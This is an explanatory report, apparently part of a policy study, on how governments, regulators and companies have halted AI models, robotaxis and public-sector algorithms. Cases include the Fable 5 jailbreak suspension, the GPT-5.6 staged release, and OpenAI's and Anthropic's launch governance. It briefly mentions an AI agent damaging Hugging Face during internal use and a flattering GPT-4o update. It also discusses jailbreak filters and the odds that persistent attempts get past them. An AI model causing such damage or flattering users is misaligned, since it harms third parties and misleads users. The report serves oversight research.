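Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to press accounts, officials wanted filters that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible with current methods. By Tuesday the talks were at an impasse. Wingrove and Metz reported that Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a lower profile to reduce friction.

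On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether he had given Anthropic a chance to fix the flaw, and who would decide on the models' return. Their letter also asked for the criteria Anthropic would have to meet, which the government had not published (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

Mythos 5 came back first, while Fable stayed offline. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list covered over 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

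The version with fewer safeguards returned first. This order made sense if officials trusted a list of known users more than a filter that had to work on everyone. It also gave defenders their tools back while the filter was still in dispute.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable to users worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker.

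Someone who keeps trying may still get past a filter that blocks 99% of attempts. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts would give them a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic therefore also looks for patterns of misuse, and keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days partly to do so. The new filter wrongly blocks more ordinary coding and debugging requests from honest users.

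The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing group, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic said CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department had banned a model whose old safeguards its own experts rated highly.

If other models could already do what Fable had done, the new filter made the world only slightly safer. The government probably gained more from Anthropic's promises about future models. The company offered officials earlier access to models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

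Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. According to Anthropic's tests, the flaw that took Fable offline would score low on the first criterion. Anthropic has reason to favor such a scale because it is under investigation, but Amazon's participation gives the scale some credibility, since Amazon reported the flaw.

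### GPT-5.6: a request before launch

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked the company to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first such request to an American AI company before a release. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

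OpenAI complied, and on 26 June, the day Lutnick let Mythos 5 partly return, it opened a preview to around 20 companies that the government had approved. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer. In practice, OpenAI submitted names and officials gave feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026).

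OpenAI's own tests had put the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, below the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Sol found flaws in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, along with some components of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making such a process the "long-term default" because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners.

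CAISI ran further tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved a wide release. The White House denied this. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model. The official cited an executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing and ruled out mandatory licences for releasing AI models.

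OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and called the government's technical abilities impressive. Neither he nor the government specified the changes, so it is hard to tell how much safer the delay made the model.

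No law required OpenAI to wait, as the White House correctly said. But OpenAI had just seen the government take away a competitor's two best models, ten days after an executive order ruled out mandatory licences. Kessler later made the threat fairly plain when he told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route, so a company that refused such a request risked an order.

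Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the result an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. His criticism applies to both cases, but OpenAI's customers fared much better than Anthropic's. They waited 13 days for a new model and could keep using GPT-5.5 in the meantime.

### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Ten days earlier, a software bug had shown some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. The Garante also objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for collecting so much of it for training, gave out false information about real people, and did not check that users were at least 13.

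The order took effect immediately and was based on the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR. ChatGPT cannot answer people without processing what they type, so OpenAI blocked it in Italy. As with Fable, the order's practical effect went beyond its wording. But the Garante's restriction applied to people in one country rather than to people of certain nationalities, so OpenAI could use internet addresses to decide whom to block and keep ChatGPT available elsewhere.

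The Garante gave OpenAI 20 days to report what it had done, and could fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. On 12 April the Garante published its conditions for ChatGPT's return, most due by the end of the month. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data, let people object to its use in training, let them correct or delete false information about themselves, and ask users their age. It also had to plan a stronger age check for later in the year.

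OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April 2023 with new notices, forms and an age question. It said it could not yet correct false statements inside the model, so it offered deletion instead. Italians got back much the same model with better rights over their data. This was a reasonable result for a data-protection case, but it did not settle whether OpenAI had trained the model lawfully. The Garante continued its investigation and fined the company €15 million in December 2024. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal.

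People could get around Italy's block on ChatGPT. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared programmers in Italy with programmers in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered, while the use of tools for evading blocks rose. The recovery suggests that many people either found a way round the block or managed without ChatGPT.

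### The Grok blocks

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were asking the chatbot Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to make them appear undressed or nearly so. xAI owned both Grok and X. Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January, and its communications minister called sexual images made without consent a serious violation of human rights. Malaysia blocked it a day later, and the Philippines did so about the middle of the month.

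Malaysia's communications regulator sent formal notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January. It judged their replies inadequate because the companies relied mainly on user reports, which might come only after the images had spread.

The governments of Malaysia and Indonesia could not change Grok itself, so they cut off access through the network, blocking the whole chatbot because of one function. Google controlled its own model, so it had been able to deal with Gemini's faulty pictures in 2024 by switching off only images of people. Users could also easily avoid the network blocks with a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. X remained available in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Grok could still answer people there.

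xAI first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January that it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X had introduced further safeguards, and Indonesia on 1 February, with a warning that it could block the chatbot again. The blocks may have hurried xAI along, but British and Californian authorities had also opened investigations, so they can't take all the credit.

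### Notice, reasons, conditions and appeal

| Case | Notice | Stated reason | Conditions for return | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A call with a 90-minute deadline, then an order effective at once | National security, without published evidence | No published criteria; private talks | Very limited review in court |
| GPT-5.6 | Talks for about a month before launch | Security; "Mythos-like" abilities | Further tests, with no published pass mark | No formal order to appeal against |
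| ChatGPT in Italy | An order effective at once | Specific breaches of data-protection law | A published list with deadlines | Italian courts |
| Grok in Malaysia | Two formal notices in the week before the block | Sexual images made without consent | Effective safeguards | Court review in principle |

Malaysia gave the clearest warning, and Italy set the clearest conditions for restoring service. Italy's regulator, the Garante, acted as abruptly as Lutnick did, so speed alone doesn't explain why the Anthropic order seemed arbitrary. In Italy, OpenAI, its users and its competitors could read what the company had done wrong and what it had to change. Anthropic had to work out the government's reasons partly from a report by one of its investors.

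Secrecy can be justified for a while in a cybersecurity case, since publishing a jailbreak would help people use it. But Lutnick could still have given Anthropic the evidence in private or stated in general terms how well the safeguards had to work. A published standard would also have let other developers check their models before launch.

Italy and Malaysia could block a service only within their own borders, and only imperfectly, whereas the US government cut off Fable's customers in every country with a letter. The US government is therefore far better placed than any other to stop a dangerous American model. But a hospital in Canada or a bank in Germany can also lose a tool because of a decision its own government had no part in.

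Courts had little influence on any of these restrictions, because each lasted less than a month. American export-control law also exempts most such decisions from the usual rules for challenging government agencies in court, so a company generally has to argue that officials exceeded their legal powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with staff in Canada, sued on these grounds on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a page from the company's lawyers, says it dropped the case after access returned. No judge decided whether answering a foreigner's question is an export, so the Commerce Department can still send another company the same letter.

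## How were robotaxis and government algorithms stopped?

Outsiders have firmer powers over robotaxis and government algorithms than they had over Claude Fable 5. Robotaxis need a permit to carry passengers on California's roads, and people can challenge government algorithms in court or through elected politicians. Anthropic did not need a permit to launch Claude Fable 5, and no judge ruled on the order that took it offline.

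### What Cruise didn't tell its regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman in a crosswalk and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which was mostly owned by General Motors (GM). The robotaxi braked hard but ran over her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

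Cruise later explained that its software had classified the crash as a side impact, when the car had hit her head-on. The software could have moved the car up to 100 feet. The car stopped sooner only because one wheel was turning at a different speed from the others, which the system registered as a failed sensor.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and Luu summarises the firm's 200-page report on his blog. At 3:45 on the morning after the collision, a Cruise director told colleagues in a chat channel that the car had moved again after the impact. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where the dragging was discussed. Early that afternoon, safety and engineering staff asked whether Cruise should take its fleet off the road. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, said no.

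Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the crash. They planned to show regulators the full video and let it "speak for itself". At the meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) on 3 October, nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), the footage its officials saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise's employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had played the whole video, but that a bad internet connection may have kept officials from seeing all of it. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the full video that afternoon, without technical trouble, and asked about the dragging themselves.

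Cruise also had to send written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. The reports it filed one day and ten days after the crash left out the dragging. A paralegal submitted the second report, and nobody had told them to mention the dragging. Cruise had given NHTSA the full video on 3 October, but without explaining what it showed.

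Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that the law firm Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm was working for Cruise and interviewed no regulators, so its finding about intent is weaker than its criticism of the executives.

### From a suspended permit to the end of Cruise

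The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency and got the full video on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test cars without a driver. Its grounds were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information.

The order took effect at once, and police could impound any car that Cruise kept running. But Cruise knew the reasons and had five days to ask for a hearing, which the DMV then had to hold within 21 days. The cars had to stay off the road in the meantime, but Cruise could get its permits back by showing that it had corrected the faults. A government can therefore act immediately and still give a company a way to answer, though Anthropic got neither published reasons nor a hearing in June 2026.

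The order applied only in California, but two days later Cruise paused its driverless service everywhere. In early November it recalled the software in 950 cars to change how they respond to such a crash. The recall addressed the first ground for the suspension, but a software update could not address the second. Vogt resigned that month. Other senior executives also left, as Michigan Public (2024) reported, and Cruise cut about 900 jobs in December.

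In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA and another $500,000 to settle a criminal case over its false report. These fines were tiny for a company on which GM had spent more than $10 billion. In December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi service, citing growing competition and the cost of expanding. The DMV never ordered Cruise to close, but the suspension kept the company out of its main market while its rival Waymo expanded, which must have made further spending much harder to justify.

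Quinn Emanuel called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". That may understate the car's role, since the DMV might have suspended the permit on safety grounds alone. Cruise's silence about the dragging certainly delayed the decision, and for 22 days after the crash the company ran its fleet with software that could have dragged another person.

### How can a recall fix cars that stay on the road?

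In the United States, a car recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a vehicle has a safety defect, together with a plan to repair it. The owner of an ordinary car may have to take it to a garage, but Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, owns its robotaxis and can send them new software, so a recall need not take any cars out of service. The word "recall" still misleads people, and ABC11's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) had to correct its initial statement that Waymo was pulling almost 4,000 cars off the road.

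Waymo had already fixed the fault behind its school-bus recall when the recall officially began. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that its cars were programmed not to get in the way of buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how they predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with flashing lights but drove on while children might be crossing, because the software classified the cars as blocking the bus.

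Waymo first saw this happen on 22 September. On 30 October its internal Field Safety Committee approved an urgent repair, which reached all 3,067 cars by 17 November. Waymo's Safety Board did not decide to hold a recall until 2 December. The recall therefore did not affect the repair, but it put the fault, the dates and 12 traffic citations on the public record. Chatbot developers rarely publish such specific details about a faulty update.

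A public record also lets a regulator check whether the repair worked. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The district wanted the cars kept away from schools at the start and end of the day. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the repair was adequate, and Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished the repair. When a company says a software recall is complete, it means that every car has the new version, which may still have the fault.

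Waymo had similar trouble on freeways in April and May 2026, when its cars drove into construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area, in one case by passing between the cones. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo restricted freeway driving while it looked for the cause. It began updating the software on 16 June and resumed freeway driving on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes another 11 times between 1 October and 9 November.

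This time the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways, from 11 November, as an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* says the ban will last until Waymo shows it has corrected the problem. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* explains that the DMV imposed the ban by adding a condition to Waymo's permit, so the cars could keep driving on city streets. Waymo then withdrew from freeways in its other markets too.

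| Waymo recall | Cars | Repair | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Software update | More incidents, and a federal inquiry |
| Entering freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Freeway limits, then a software update | More incidents that autumn |
| Entering closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving; Waymo is still working on the software | No freeway service |
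| Responding badly to police directing traffic, November 2026 | 4,488 | Software update, finished on 6 November | Too early to tell |

Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) notes that nobody was hurt in the closed-lane incidents. Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is roughly right, taking the whole fleet off the road could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers would travel with human drivers instead. But the figure is an average over all driving, so it is weak evidence about safety in construction zones. Taking the cars off freeways only kept most of the benefit, and this was possible because the fault occurred in a place the DMV could name in a permit.

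### Why governments gave up 61 algorithms

Government agencies use algorithms to look for benefit fraud, predict crime and identify children at risk. For *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for systems that agencies in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. They asked experts in each country for examples and searched news reports and official documents, mostly in 2020. They found 61 cases, then studied 12 closely and interviewed 23 people about them.

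A case could have several causes, so the figures below add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Cases | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system worked | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
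| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 | 10% |
| The supplier withdrew the system | 3 | 5% |
| Other | 5 | 8% |

On average, a case had more than two of these causes. For example, journalists had also criticised the system in almost every case where an official body wrote a critical review. We can't tell from the counts which cause came first or which would have been enough alone.

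Courts were also involved in fewer cases than the 19 that the table lists as legal actions. Nine of those were city council votes to ban facial recognition or predictive policing. The other ten, about one in six of all cases, were lawsuits and formal complaints.

Another 18 of the 61 were bans that Redden and colleagues classed as pre-emptive, though some of the police forces may already have tried the technology. Agencies had started work on the other 43 systems. They cancelled 3 during development, 9 after a trial and 31 (72%) after the systems were in use, making or guiding decisions about people. Chappidi and Singh found a similar pattern in their database of AI incidents. Both samples miss projects that agencies quietly dropped.

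The German state of Baden-Württemberg asked outside researchers to evaluate PRECOBS, a crime prediction system, while police were still testing it. Their review informed the state's decision not to adopt it. Australia, by contrast, ran its "robodebt" system for nearly four years despite critical reviews, news coverage and legal challenges. The system wrongly accused people of having received too much in benefits and left them to prove otherwise.

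Nari Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied how systems came to be abandoned in 40 cases. They describe six phases, which campaigners may go through more than once. Somebody learns that the algorithm exists or does harm (discovery), works out what is wrong with it (diagnosis) and tells others (dissemination). Critics and the owner then argue about it (dialogue) until the owner, or someone with power over the owner, decides to end its use (decision) and does so (death). Redden's counts don't show that this process can stall at any phase, including discovery if nobody knows that a fraud detector exists.

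### SyRI: six years to a ruling

The Dutch government's System Risk Indication, or SyRI, combined records on work, benefits, taxes, housing and other subjects to pick out people who might be committing fraud. The law behind it, which parliament had approved with little debate, took effect in 2014. Officials used SyRI mainly in poorer neighbourhoods and did not tell residents when it flagged them.

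Civil liberties groups and two writers took the Dutch state to court in 2018, and the country's largest trade union later joined them. Dutch law allows organisations to sue in the public interest, which mattered because residents who don't know that a computer has flagged them can hardly bring a case about it.

On 5 February 2020 the district court in The Hague ruled that the SyRI law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The state had refused to disclose how the system calculated risk, so the judges could not check whether it discriminated. They found that the law was not transparent enough to justify such a large intrusion. They accepted that a government may use new technology against fraud, so a more open system might have been allowed. The government stopped using SyRI and did not appeal.

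The ruling came about six years after the law took effect and nearly two years after the groups sued. Nobody can say how many people SyRI had harmed by then, for the same reason that those people could not sue individually.

### England's exam grades: four days to a reversal

When the pandemic forced the British government to cancel school exams in 2020, England's exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. Ofqual worried that teachers would be too generous, so for most classes it set the predictions aside. It used the school's past results and its pupils' earlier marks to estimate what grades the school would get, then assigned those grades to pupils in order of rank.

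Suppose a teacher thinks five pupils in a class of 20 deserve an A, but the school's record suggests only two. The top two pupils get an A and the third gets a B, however good her work was. Very small classes kept their teachers' predictions because there was too little data for reliable statistics. Private schools have more small classes, so they benefited.

Pupils received their A-level results, which decide university places, on Thursday 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of teachers' predictions. Pupils protested in the streets, lawyers prepared cases, and members of the governing party complained. Scotland had already dropped a similar method on 11 August. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual and the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, agreed to give every pupil the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher.

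By then, universities had turned down about 15,000 applicants who now qualified for their first choice. Some had given the places to other students, so they asked these applicants to wait a year. Another drawback of the reversal was that the share of A and A* grades rose from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third.

Redden and Grant wrote in *Learning from cancelled systems* that this case exposed some of the deepest worries about bias in such algorithms. SyRI raised the same worries. The exam algorithm was withdrawn much faster because every pupil got a result on the same morning and could compare it with what a teacher expected. Their parents could also vote, and Ofqual already had the teachers' grades to use instead. Robodebt's victims received their letters one at a time, and many had no money and little public sympathy.

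### What carries over to chatbots and frontier models?

Requiring a permit gives a regulator the power to intervene before anything goes wrong. The DMV could withdraw permission for one of Cruise's functions or its whole service without having to find an old law that might apply, as the Commerce Department had to with Claude Fable 5. A permit for a hosted model could similarly allow, for example, general conversation but not unsupervised work on other people's computers. Those limits would be harder to define, because anyone can tell whether a car is on a freeway, but a request to test a company's network for weaknesses looks much the same whether or not the company has agreed to it.

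Robotaxi permits also cover driving on public roads, and a robotaxi is harmless in its garage. But an AI agent can do damage while its developer is only using it internally, as OpenAI's did to Hugging Face. A permit required only from public launch would have come too late for that incident.

A duty to report incidents would also work well for AI agents used inside companies, but Cruise shows the risk of relying on it. The company filed its reports on time but left out the worst part of the crash. Cruise could not keep this secret because the crash happened in the street, firefighters had to free the woman from under the car, and other officials had seen the video. If an AI agent misbehaves during internal use, there may be no outside witnesses, so a regulator would need the company's logs and some way to question the staff who understand them.

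Standing, the right to bring a case, is harder to transfer. A US federal court normally requires the person suing to show a concrete injury of their own. A customer who loses access to a model can show one fairly easily, but someone who fears that an unreleased model is dangerous cannot. A rule like the Dutch one would help only if the public-interest group knew the model existed.

Courts may be better at stopping a particular use of a model than at stopping the model itself. The judges in The Hague ended one programme and left the government's computers and databases alone. If a benefits office let a chatbot decide which claimants were lying, a court could forbid that use without preventing anyone else from using the chatbot. This could work even with an open-weight model, because the order would bind the office.

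Waymo's kind of recall, by contrast, works only where one company controls every copy. It suits hosted models, whose developers already replace faulty versions overnight. But those developers don't file a public record of what the fault was, when they noticed it and who approved the repair. Waymo's filing on school buses made it much easier for NHTSA to ask a year later why the cars were still driving past the buses.

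## Who inside a company can stop a model, and have they done so?

Waymo told the federal regulator which internal committee had approved a repair to its robotaxis' software, and when. AI developers publish rules about who may stop a model, but seldom disclose when anyone has done so.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta have all set capability thresholds. People have to judge whether a model has reached a threshold and decide whether its safeguards are good enough for launch.

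| Company | Who applies the thresholds | Who decides on a launch | Who may overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders | The chief executive, or someone he designates | The board, and the non-profit's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The same two people | The board and, in special cases, the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
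| Google DeepMind | Its researchers, who report to internal safety councils | The councils and Google's executives | Alphabet's leadership |
| Meta | Its own experts | Senior leaders | Mark Zuckerberg |

Google DeepMind and Meta keep these decisions within management. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, an internal council had to approve the safety case for any model that had reached a threshold before the model could go on general release. Under Meta's framework of the same year, the company had to stop developing a model if its leaders judged the risk critical. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes at Meta, and Google's two founders control most of those at its parent company, Alphabet, so a director who objected to a launch could do little except argue or resign. Neither company is known to have stopped a frontier model through these processes.

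### OpenAI's two layers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the chief executive decide whether to launch a model and accept whatever risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group reviews each model's tests and can recommend a launch, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". He or his delegate appoints its members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, so an adviser who objected too often might not get a second term.

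The group also reviews changes to the framework, but the chief executive has the final say on those too, unless the board reverses him. He can therefore relax a rule as well as decide whether a model meets it.

The Safety and Security Committee is the main check on OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI set it up in May 2024, with Altman as a member. Earlier that month Jan Leike, who had helped lead the company's work on controlling future AI, had resigned and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" for "shiny products", Fortune (2024) reported. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and the lawyer Nicole Seligman. OpenAI said that the committee and the full board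 could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed.

The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI restructured as a for-profit company controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to this on several conditions, including that the committee belong to the non-profit and have the power to require safeguards, up to halting a release. Another condition is that, on safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the company's mission of benefiting humanity, not shareholders' profits.

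Matt O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, asked Kolter whether the committee had ever held back a release. Kolter declined to say because its proceedings were confidential. He answered in court six months later, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the restructuring, quotes his testimony that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He added that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back.

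This is the best evidence that a board committee at a leading developer has delayed models. But Kolter did not say which models were delayed, for how long, or what worried the committee. He testified on 12 May 2026, so he cannot have been referring to Astra or to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled in September. Two formal requests may understate the committee's influence, because executives who expect hard questions have a reason to fix problems before it meets.

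### Can part-time directors oversee OpenAI?

The committee's members are all part-time. When Kolter's role attracted attention in 2025, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", especially if the committee could hire staff. Calvin is also one of the people behind Not For Private Gain, which a year later found no public evidence that the non-profit had anyone dedicated to overseeing the company. Without staff, the committee has to rely largely on the executives it may need to overrule for information.

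OpenAI has also not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, or explained which decisions count as "safety and security". A launch presumably counts, but it is less clear whether the committee could forbid a test or a training run. The non-profit says the committee's oversight covers safety practices throughout OpenAI, which suggests it could at least examine internal use.

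Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's alignment research from 2017 to 2021 and later tested frontier models for the US government, joined the committee in September 2026. According to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*, he has said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His views and technical background probably make him harder to reassure with a presentation.

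Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that Christiano was joining the boards of both the non-profit and the company, but the OpenAI Foundation says he will only observe the company's board, without a vote. Almost all the non-profit's directors also sit on the company's board, and the agreements with the attorneys general required a second director, besides Kolter, who sits only on the non-profit's. As an observer, Christiano appears to meet that requirement.

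The chief executive ordinarily decides whether to launch, but the committee can step in. Jordan News describes the committee as having final authority over releases, which is true only in that sense.

### Who assembles the evidence?

A committee can act only on the risks it hears about. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks, and described the change as streamlining before a share offering. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the two accounts agree that separate specialists now handle biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI says the specialists report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

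The change may be harmless, because a biology specialist may well judge biological risks better than a general team. But noticing a risk that spans fields, such as a model that can both hack and speed up AI research, now depends more on Jain.

OpenAI's rules were also incomplete when it needed them. Its Preparedness Framework requires it to halt development of a model at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that threshold, but Not For Private Gain points out that the company had not done so when Astra reached it. OpenAI developed the safeguards afterwards, then judged them good enough for release. The halt rule still helped by forcing a pause, but the company was free to choose what would end the pause.

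OpenAI has since proposed an earlier check. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company was still working on a framework for this.

### Anthropic's officer, board and trust

Anthropic gives one employee much of the work that OpenAI gives its advisory group. In the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic committed to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer and to letting staff report breaches of the policy anonymously. The officer and the chief executive jointly decided whether a model had passed a threshold and whether to launch it. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took the job in October 2024. A co-founder is in a better position than most employees to refuse the chief executive, but he also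 has a large financial stake in the company's success.

Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose a majority of the directors. The trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock, according to Fortune's report on the company's October 2026 filing for a share offering. The seven co-founders keep 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else through a company they own.

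The trust's usual power is therefore indirect. If Anthropic were about to launch a dangerous model, the trustees could try to replace directors, and the new directors could replace the chief executive. That is a serious threat over several months, but the process is too slow to stop a launch that is only days away.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says the trust has a more direct say in one situation. Both the board and the trust have to approve if Anthropic wants to go ahead partly because of a model's *marginal risk*, meaning how much it adds to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Nobody outside the company knows of a model that the board or the trust has stopped. Amodei announced the delays of November 2026 himself, but the officer, the directors or the trustees may have influenced him in private.

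### The GPT-4 test in India

In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve such tests first, but Microsoft went ahead without its approval.

When the *New York Times* asked about the test in 2024, Microsoft at first denied that it had used GPT-4. It later confirmed that small trials had mixed in results from an early version of the model. It also admitted that the safety board had not reviewed the trials beforehand, but said the board had approved them later.

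Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, discussed the episode at the Musk trial. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model was a huge risk, but said OpenAI needed to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Precedents matter because a company that skips a review when little is at stake may find it easier to skip later ones.

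OpenAI's directors learned of the test by chance. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that an employee mentioned it to one of them after a six-hour board meeting in which Altman had not brought it up.

Musk's lawyer also alleged that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely said none was required. According to Piedmont Exedra, the lawyer asked an expert witness to assume this was true. This allegation is much weaker evidence than the India case, which Microsoft confirmed.

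### One week to test GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. Two months later the *Washington Post* reported that the company had compressed its tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. One employee told the newspaper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI had invited staff to the launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release.

OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but accepted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a week may be enough to run every test on a list but leaves little time to look into a strange result or repeat a test that went wrong. Once a company has planned the launch party, a tester who wants another week has to justify a delay.

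The launch took place the day before Google's annual developer conference, so OpenAI probably wanted to launch first, though the date alone does not prove it. OpenAI made a similar mistake a year later, when it launched the flattering update to GPT-4o despite its testers' doubts.

### Why did Anthropic change its promise to pause?

From 2023, Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough in time. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced this policy with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which has a separate appendix on commitments related to competitors. Axios wrote that the company had "dialed back" the pause commitment.

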